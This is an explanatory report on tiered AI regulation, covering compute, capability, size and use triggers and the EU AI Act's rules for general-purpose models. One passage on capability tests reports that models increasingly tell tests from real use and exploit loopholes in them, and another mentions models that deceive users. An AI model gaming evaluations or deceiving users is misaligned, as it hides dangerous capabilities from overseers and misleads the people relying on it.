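# Tiered AI regulation: heavy duties for frontier developers, lighter rules for other models

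## What a regulatory tier is and why AI laws use them

Tiered AI regulation places heavier legal duties on the most advanced AI models, or on the companies that develop them, than on others. The European Union and several US states regulate AI this way, and drafts for a US federal law would do the same. The idea is much older than AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned when he vetoed an AI safety bill, gives two American examples. A bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal labour law. Both thresholds are meant to keep duties in proportion to the risk and affordable for the organisations that owe them.

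The top tier of an AI regulation scheme is the group of models or developers with the heaviest duties. A scheme may also have a baseline tier of lighter duties for models or developers below the top. A trigger is the fact that brings a duty into force, and a threshold is the number at which the trigger takes effect. Under the EU's AI Act, the usual trigger for the top tier is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Developers of smaller general-purpose models still have to keep technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Most US measures set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP as of May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two thresholds in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026).

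Lawmakers have no common name for the models in the top tier. The EU calls them "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, used "dual-use foundation models". Researchers and companies mostly say "frontier models". Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of workshops in 2023, distinguished two meanings of that term. A frontier model can be one at or beyond the current cutting edge, so older models leave the category as the field advances. Or it can be any model above a certain level of risk, so the category gradually fills with models far behind the state of the art. Toner and Fist thought the first definition more feasible, but granted that risk was the reason to regulate at all.

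### Four kinds of trigger

Because risk varies continuously, any threshold will put some models on the wrong side. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the errors as false positives, where a harmless model or company carries heavy duties, and false negatives, where a dangerous one escapes them. It notes that people differ in which error they would rather tolerate. When lawmakers choose a trigger, they are partly choosing between these errors.

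Bommasani and colleagues sort triggers by what they describe: the developer, the resources used to build the model, the model itself, or its impact after release. In AI law these are mostly company size, training compute, tested capability and use. By default, they advise picking the trigger that fits the rule's purpose. They also consider how early the quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. These practical concerns often favor a different trigger.

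**Training compute** is by far the most common trigger, largely because developers estimate it before a training run to budget for chips, and so know in advance which rules will apply. It is also a single number with fairly settled methods of measurement, and the operators of large data centres may be able to verify it.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. The Institute for Law and AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions built on nested proxies tend to stop serving their purpose. For example, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at coding and search, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI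 had concentrated on post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. By Epoch AI's rough figures, spending $2 million on the newer post-training let a $20 million initial run match the results of a $200 million one.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold in other ways. Many models now perform better when they do more computation while answering, and *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing compute thresholds, found that none of them attaches any duty to this "inference" compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets comparable capability with much less computation. How to count training compute is also disputed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether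 a developer should count a failed run twice when it restarts from a saved point, or count the compute that another model used to generate the training data. Any answer gives companies some room to stay just below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this to the US rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into small ones.

A compute threshold can also cover too many models, because more ordinary models cross a fixed line as chips get cheaper. The Institute for Law and AI cites the US export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its operations per second. Commercial machines soon passed the limit, the government raised it repeatedly, and eventually the measure became useless. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone, and that it may work best as a simple first filter for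 deciding who should be examined more closely.

A capability trigger applies when tests show, or a regulator judges, that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon or find and exploit software flaws on its own. It stays useful longer than a compute threshold because it covers a dangerous model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But nobody can test a model until it exists, so a capability trigger can govern the model's release but is hard to apply to the decision to train it.

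The tests are also unreliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow model trained on the right data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on tests of general ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if discovering a dangerous capability brings heavy duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. A law can address this by making the tests compulsory or having outsiders run them, but it then needs some other trigger to determine who must be tested.

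A law can set tiers by **company size**, measured by the developer's revenue, staff or spending. Anyone with access to the accounts can check these figures before a model exists. The test spares start-ups, and changes in training methods don't affect it. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of the usual form of this test. Leading AI developers can have few staff, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small organisation can build a highly influential model. The test would also cover a large manufacturer that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a threshold based on AI spending alone, which would exclude the manufacturer but still miss a small developer that builds a model cheaply.

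A use trigger depends on what people do with a system, such as screening job applicants or deciding insurance claims, and sometimes on how many people rely on it. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Use triggers suit harms like discrimination in hiring, which have little to do with how advanced the model is. But the facts about a system's use emerge late, and even then the developer may not know them, particularly if the model is open-weight, meaning that its trained parameters are public and anyone can run or modify it.

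Some dangers also exist before any use. A model that deceives its users acquired that tendency in training, and the users are in a poor position to detect it. Rules triggered by use can also cover too much. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected someone's access to a job or a service. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, on a plain reading, a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

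The Institute for Law and AI considers two further options, which are to define tiers directly by risk or by novelty. Using risk would be the most precise approach but also the hardest to apply, because the science of measuring risk from these models is young. US chemicals law uses novelty, requiring manufacturers to get a licence for any substance that is not on the regulator's list of known ones. Under a similar rule for AI, models would leave the top tier once regulators understood them, though someone would still have to decide what counts as understood.

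In practice, most definitions combine triggers, and joining them with "or" covers more models than joining them with "and". SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, tried both. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as models trained with that much compute in 2024. The "or" widened the top tier to include capable models that were cheap to train. The final text dropped the performance test and covered only models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The Institute for Law and AI observes that this kept the bill from covering models that had become cheap to train. It also excluded cheap models that were dangerous, which the May version could have covered.

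### What the top tier owes

The duties in these schemes range from telling the public a few facts to asking the government for permission. The lightest is disclosure, which requires a developer to publish information about its model, testing and safety practices, or give it to a regulator in confidence. The company already has much of this information, so the cost is modest. The next is incident reporting, which requires the developer to tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong. In three of the US state measures that CSIS compared, the usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Bommasani and colleagues favor this duty because it costs a company little until there is an incident, and because regulators can learn of harms they had not thought to list. They caution that incidents in other fields are under-reported even where reporting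 is mandatory.

A safety framework is a developer's written set of rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. CSIS examined nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that all of them include a duty or commitment to write and publish one, so it is the closest thing to a common standard. The weakness is that developers write their own rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a framework's practices to be adequate to the risk. It also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

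Brundage and colleagues define an independent audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, by a third party with deep access to non-public information. Auditors can check whether a company follows its own framework or whether its safeguards are good enough, though judging the safeguards is much harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate the specialised workforce at only a few hundred people, and they consider the upper two of their four proposed levels of assurance not yet feasible.

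A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must make a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Auditors look for faults, but a safety case requires more than the absence of known ones. A licence is the strictest requirement, because the developer may not train or release the model until an authority agrees. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, though Toner and Fist judged that same year that neither regulators nor risk management methods were ready for it.

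Some duties work only with certain triggers. A licence to train has to apply before training begins, so its trigger must be known by then, which in practice means planned compute or company size. A capability test can serve as the trigger for a licence to release. Incident reporting works with any of these triggers.

### Why the most advanced models are not the only dangerous ones

When a dangerous capability first appears, more or less only the most advanced models have it, so lawmakers could regulate a handful of companies and leave everyone else alone. Less advanced models later gain the capability too, and regulating only those companies is then no longer enough.

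*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how AI capabilities spread as training becomes more efficient. Chips deliver more computation per dollar each year, and better training methods get more performance out of the same computation. A company with a fixed budget can therefore train a better model than it could a year earlier, and any given level of performance costs less to reach. Suppose that the ability to design a dangerous virus first appears in a model that costs a billion dollars to train. Only a few companies can build such a model at first, but as the cost falls, dozens and then hundreds can build one with the same dangerous ability.

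Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A top tier whose threshold rises with the frontier therefore moves steadily further from the compute needed for a given dangerous capability.

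A rule aimed only at leading developers will therefore miss cheap dangerous models. California's governor gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Pilz and colleagues argue that oversight of the largest developers can still address the most severe risks for a time, because dangerous capabilities will most likely appear at those developers first. A rule aimed at every model would also reach the cheap dangerous ones, but it would burden the developers of many harmless models. Tiered laws try to address both problems by placing heavy duties on the leading developers and lighter ones on the rest.

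## The EU AI Act: what each tier must do

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two sets of tiers. One sorts AI systems (finished products such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants) by what people use them for. The other sorts general-purpose AI models, on which many of those products run, by how capable they are. Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its work. One product can involve a model provider, a system provider and a deployer, each with its own duties.

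### How models got their own tiers

The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, set tiers only for uses of AI. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By late 2023 the negotiators were stuck on what that chapter should require. Stanford CRFM, a university AI research centre, reported at the time that Parliament wanted binding requirements, while the Commission and Spain, which was chairing the Council, wanted two tiers. France, Germany and Italy preferred "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements.

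Google opposed extra tiers in an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Negotiators were then discussing two new categories, "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". Google wanted them to drop the second category and regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. It argued that training compute is a poor measure of risk, partly because developers may test two models with equal compute very differently. It also objected to counting users, since a model with a few users in critical sectors could do more harm than one that millions use for trivial tasks.

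If there had to be another tier, Google wanted capability tests to define it. It acknowledged that these tests were immature and that capability is not the same as risk. It also wanted voluntary codes to specify which tests would count, and it opposed a general requirement for outside testing. Under this proposal, developers would have had considerable influence over the tests that determined their duties.

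Stanford CRFM published a compromise proposal on 1 December 2023. Every foundation model would go into a public register, and its provider would publish a report on its data sources, compute, energy use, capabilities and test results. The centre judged that most of these disclosures would cost little because companies already had the information, but its estimates excluded legal costs. Models in a "high-impact" tier would also require adversarial testing, external audits, cybersecurity measures and reporting of harmful incidents.

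A model would have entered the high-impact tier based on its demonstrated effect on society, which regulators might measure by the number of paying customers, users or applications built on it. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to declare which models they used, so that regulators could count how many of these systems used each model. This would have linked the two sets of tiers, because widespread use in high-risk systems would have moved a model up.

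The final Act keeps them separate. Its duties for models closely resemble the Stanford proposal. It requires disclosure for all models, and testing, security and incident reporting for those in the top tier. Unlike the proposal, it does not require external audits. A model usually enters the top tier when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a criterion Google opposed. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, as Google had suggested.

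### Tiers for AI systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, added the newest ban. It applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also applies to the provider of a general image generator not intended for this use if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against them.

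The Act permits high-risk systems but places heavier duties on their providers and deployers than it does for any other permitted use. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

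The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish between closely related uses under Annex III. An assistant that checks emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk because it helps to classify the calls, while a tool that transcribes garbled calls and picks out keywords is not. A system can still be high-risk if a person makes the final decision. Providers can claim an exemption for a system that, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, but not if the system profiles people.

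Below the high-risk level, providers and deployers of some systems have only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or marking AI-generated images. For the remaining systems, the Act imposes almost no duties. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but since the Omnibus they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

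### Tiers for models

The baseline tier covers every general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a hundredth of the one for the top tier.

Article 53 gives providers of these models four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and hand it to regulators on request;
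- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who refuse to let AI developers use their work;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Only the training summary has to be published. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence is free and they publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. Much of what the documentation would contain may then be public anyway, although weights alone reveal little about how a developer tested a model. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply in the top tier, so providers of open-weight models with systemic risk have the full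 set of duties.

Article 55 adds four more duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

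The article doesn't specify which tests are enough or how much risk is too much. For that, providers can rely on a code of practice or, once one exists, a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own approach is adequate. The European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and that the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026. For now, most of the practical detail is in the Code.

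### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help any model provider comply with Article 53, and its third chapter, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers Article 55. The experts who led the work on it assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would need that third chapter.

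A company that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework. The framework divides each main risk into tiers of severity, explains how much risk the company will accept, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning of dangerous capabilities. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a top-tier model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.

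Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The safeguards might include filtering dangerous material out of the training data or releasing the model in stages, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the Code. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, notes that signatories agree to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable.

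The company sends the AI Office a model report describing the results and its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* adds that signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and that the Code generally calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests. This restores some of the outside scrutiny that Article 55 lacks. The company keeps monitoring the model after release. According to the Future of Life Institute, after a serious incident the company sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

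Together, the framework and the model report resemble a safety case. The framework sets the acceptable level of risk in advance, and the report gives evidence that a particular model is within it. Signatories also promise that their framework will be at least state of the art. This partly provides the standard of adequacy that ARI found missing from existing laws, but only for companies that choose to sign.

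The company still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and it can release the model without a licence or other approval from the AI Office. The Act gives the Office even less control over training. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Signatories promise to run lighter evaluations during development, but they don't need permission to start a training run.

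### Who owes what: a hospital triage tool

Suppose a software company makes a tool that reads nurses' notes in an emergency department and ranks patients by urgency. The tool runs on a top-tier model, which the company rents from a large AI developer.

Triage tools of this kind are high-risk under one of two annexes to the Act. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that is a medical device and needs a third-party check is high-risk as a regulated product under Annex I. A tool that ranks patients without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis is high-risk under Annex III. The Act's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III tools and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I tools. The later date therefore applies to tools that make clinical judgements, which could arguably do more harm, although medical device law already covers them.

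The model's provider has all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 whether or not any hospital uses the model. It must also tell the toolmaker what the model can and cannot do. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the toolmaker needs to comply. The Omnibus exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A provider of a smaller open-source model could therefore be exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53 and still have to give the toolmaker much of the same information.

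The toolmaker has the most to do. Article 16, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes it responsible for meeting all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It needs suitable data for any training and testing it does, technical documentation, a design that lets staff oversee the tool, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the tool after release. Before selling the tool, it must also show that the tool meets the requirements. If the tool is a medical device that needs an outside check, the body that assesses the device also assesses the AI. If the tool falls only under Annex III, the toolmaker can do the assessment itself.

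The hospital is the deployer, and Article 26 sets out its duties. It must follow the toolmaker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell staff before introducing the tool. For an Annex III tool, the hospital must also tell patients that it is using AI to help make decisions about them. If the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and alert the provider and the authorities. A public hospital would also have to assess the effect of an Annex III tool on fundamental rights.

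The toolmaker and the hospital would have the same duties if the tool ran on a much smaller model. This makes sense because a patient wrongly sent to the back of the queue suffers the same harm whichever model made the mistake. The model provider's work under Article 55 also doesn't establish whether the tool is safe. A systemic-risk assessment covers large-scale harms, such as the model helping someone build a weapon, and a model could do well on it and still misread the symptoms of a heart attack.

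In this example, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the tool. If the same company had made both, the AI Office would supervise the tool too, under a power that the Omnibus strengthened. National authorities would still supervise the tool if it were a medical device.

### Dates, enforcement and fines

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but did not change the schedule for models. The high-risk duties would have started in August 2026 for Annex III uses and in August 2027 for Annex I products. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published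 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems.

| Tier | Duties apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025; newest ban from 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Uses with transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
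| All general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |

A provider of a top-tier model already has all its duties, while most duties on the toolmaker and the hospital do not begin until December 2027 or August 2028. Even then, high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Two similar tools could therefore face different rules depending on when their makers first sold them.

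The duties for models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to fix problems or recall the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from the technology law society SCL.

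Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or that refuses to give it information or access. The limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could pay up to €3 billion. The limit is the same in both model tiers, although top-tier providers have more duties they could breach. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the provider made under the Code.

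For violations involving AI systems, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance vendor's guide. The Omnibus extended this to somewhat larger firms. Article 101 has no such rule, so a small developer of a general-purpose model could in principle face the full €15 million, although the fine would have to be proportionate.

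Enforcement will also depend on whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to examine what companies send it. In 2025, the experts behind the Code's safety chapter recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that the Office had nobody whose job was to follow developments at the frontier.

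## The EU AI Act: how a model enters or leaves the top tier

The AI Act defines its top tier by capability, but in practice a model usually enters it because of the compute used to train it. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators should assess these with benchmarks and other technical tools, but the consolidated version of 27 July 2026 still specifies no benchmark. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

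The European Commission can also place a model in the top tier by designating it. According to a Commission FAQ, providers that stay below 10^25 FLOP are not expected to notify anyone or meet the top-tier duties unless the Commission designates their model. A developer whose own tests show that a model below this threshold rivals the best ones can therefore wait for the Commission to designate it, without reporting it first.

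### Notifying the Commission

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. This deadline can fall before training ends, because developers reserve computing capacity long in advance. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's compute before the main pre-training run. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

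A provider can estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at half of it, pass 10^25 FLOP after about 23 days. The provider can also estimate it from the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it just inside the top tier.

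The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, including after release, and notify the Commission if the total passes 10^25 FLOP.

Compute used after release matters because the European Commission treats every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model. A provider can't restart the count by renaming an upgraded version. The rule can also help providers, because the Commission accepts that the grace period for older models, which runs until August 2027, may cover a version released now.

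### Arguing that a model does not belong

A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The provider bears the burden of proof. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and under the guidelines these must manifestly call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Benchmark scores slightly below those of the leading models would probably not be enough.

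The provider should submit the benchmark results it has, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The European Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, taking into account how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model has mediocre scores and used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a much better case than one whose model used 10^26. Safeguards don't count as a reason to leave the tier, because the Commission thinks they manage a systemic risk the model still has.

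Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider must meet all the top-tier duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example if further training could have made the model much more capable.

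### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. The Commission has to show that such a model belongs in the top tier, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold has to show that its model does not.

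Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024), lists the criteria. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which can be indicated by cost, training time or energy use. The Commission also considers the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and scalability, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of these criteria. A widely used model could therefore qualify for the top tier because of its reach, even if it is less capable than frontier models.

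Designation under Annex XIII takes effect when the Commission informs the provider, so the provider has no additional duties for the period before. If a provider fails to notify the Commission that its model is above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model. The duties then apply from when the model passed the threshold, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify it.

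A provider whose model is designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before asking for reassessment. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission may then reassess the model, and if it keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 gives this right only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. A model that entered the top tier by training compute has no equivalent way to leave as it ages. The European Commission says, however, that it may consider information the provider submits after the notice and may set conditions for a later reassessment. Otherwise, the model stays in the top tier unless the Commission raises the threshold.

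Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of top-tier models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52 and its guidance for model providers mention no designation so far, though one may have been made. Designating models case by case would take expert staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

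### What compute counts

The July 2025 guidelines explain both compute thresholds, starting with the 10^23 FLOP floor for the baseline tier. The Act's recitals suggest that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general-purpose. To turn this into a compute figure, the Commission examined eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It preferred compute to parameter count because compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data.

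The floor of 10^23 FLOP is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even though it generates text and exceeds the floor. A model that only plays chess or models the weather is not general-purpose either. In exceptional cases, a model below the floor can still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

For the baseline tier, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the top tier, it counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning. The top-tier rule partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about training data generated by another model. If that data isn't public, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including any data it discarded. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best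 ten counts the compute for all 100. If it builds on existing model weights, it also counts the compute that went into them.

The European Commission lets providers leave out several other kinds of compute:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- testing the model, including adversarial testing;
- research that helps only by teaching the staff something, such as failed experiments whose results they discard;
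- training the larger "parent" model in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training.

The exclusion for distillation is probably the most important. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then spends 10^24 generating answers from it and 2 × 10^24 training a small model to imitate them. The small model's total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, although much of its ability comes from a model trained with far more compute than the threshold. Counting the large model's compute would put even a weak imitation of a top-tier model in the top tier, but because it is excluded, the Commission would have to use designation to reach a distilled model that was nearly as capable as its parent.

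### When a downstream developer becomes a provider

Many companies take a model that someone else made and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a downstream developer becomes the provider of a new model, so the Commission gave a rule of thumb. The developer becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For models that follow the formula above, this means more than a third as much training data, or more than 5 trillion tokens if the original used 15 trillion.

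The table applies the rule to five modifications.

| Original model (FLOP) | One third | Modification | Result for the downstream developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Provider in the baseline tier |
| 8 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Provider; total of 1.1 × 10^25 creates the presumption of systemic risk |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider |
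| 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Provider in the top tier |

A downstream developer that becomes a provider in the baseline tier has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model was in the top tier, the Commission presumes the modified model is too, and the developer must notify the Commission and take on the top-tier duties.

The rule leaves a gap just above 10^25 FLOP. If a downstream developer uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The modification used less than a third of the original model's compute, so the downstream developer is not a provider, and the original provider's own model is still below the threshold. By these rules of thumb, nobody has top-tier duties for the modified model.

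If a downstream developer doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a top-tier original and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. This can be much stricter. For the 6 × 10^24 model in the table, the limit would fall from 2 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^22, a sixtieth as much. Original developers who keep their compute secret can therefore leave the companies that build on their models with a lower limit.

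The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Many European businesses modify existing models rather than build their own, and a small change should not "unduly" burden them, a spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

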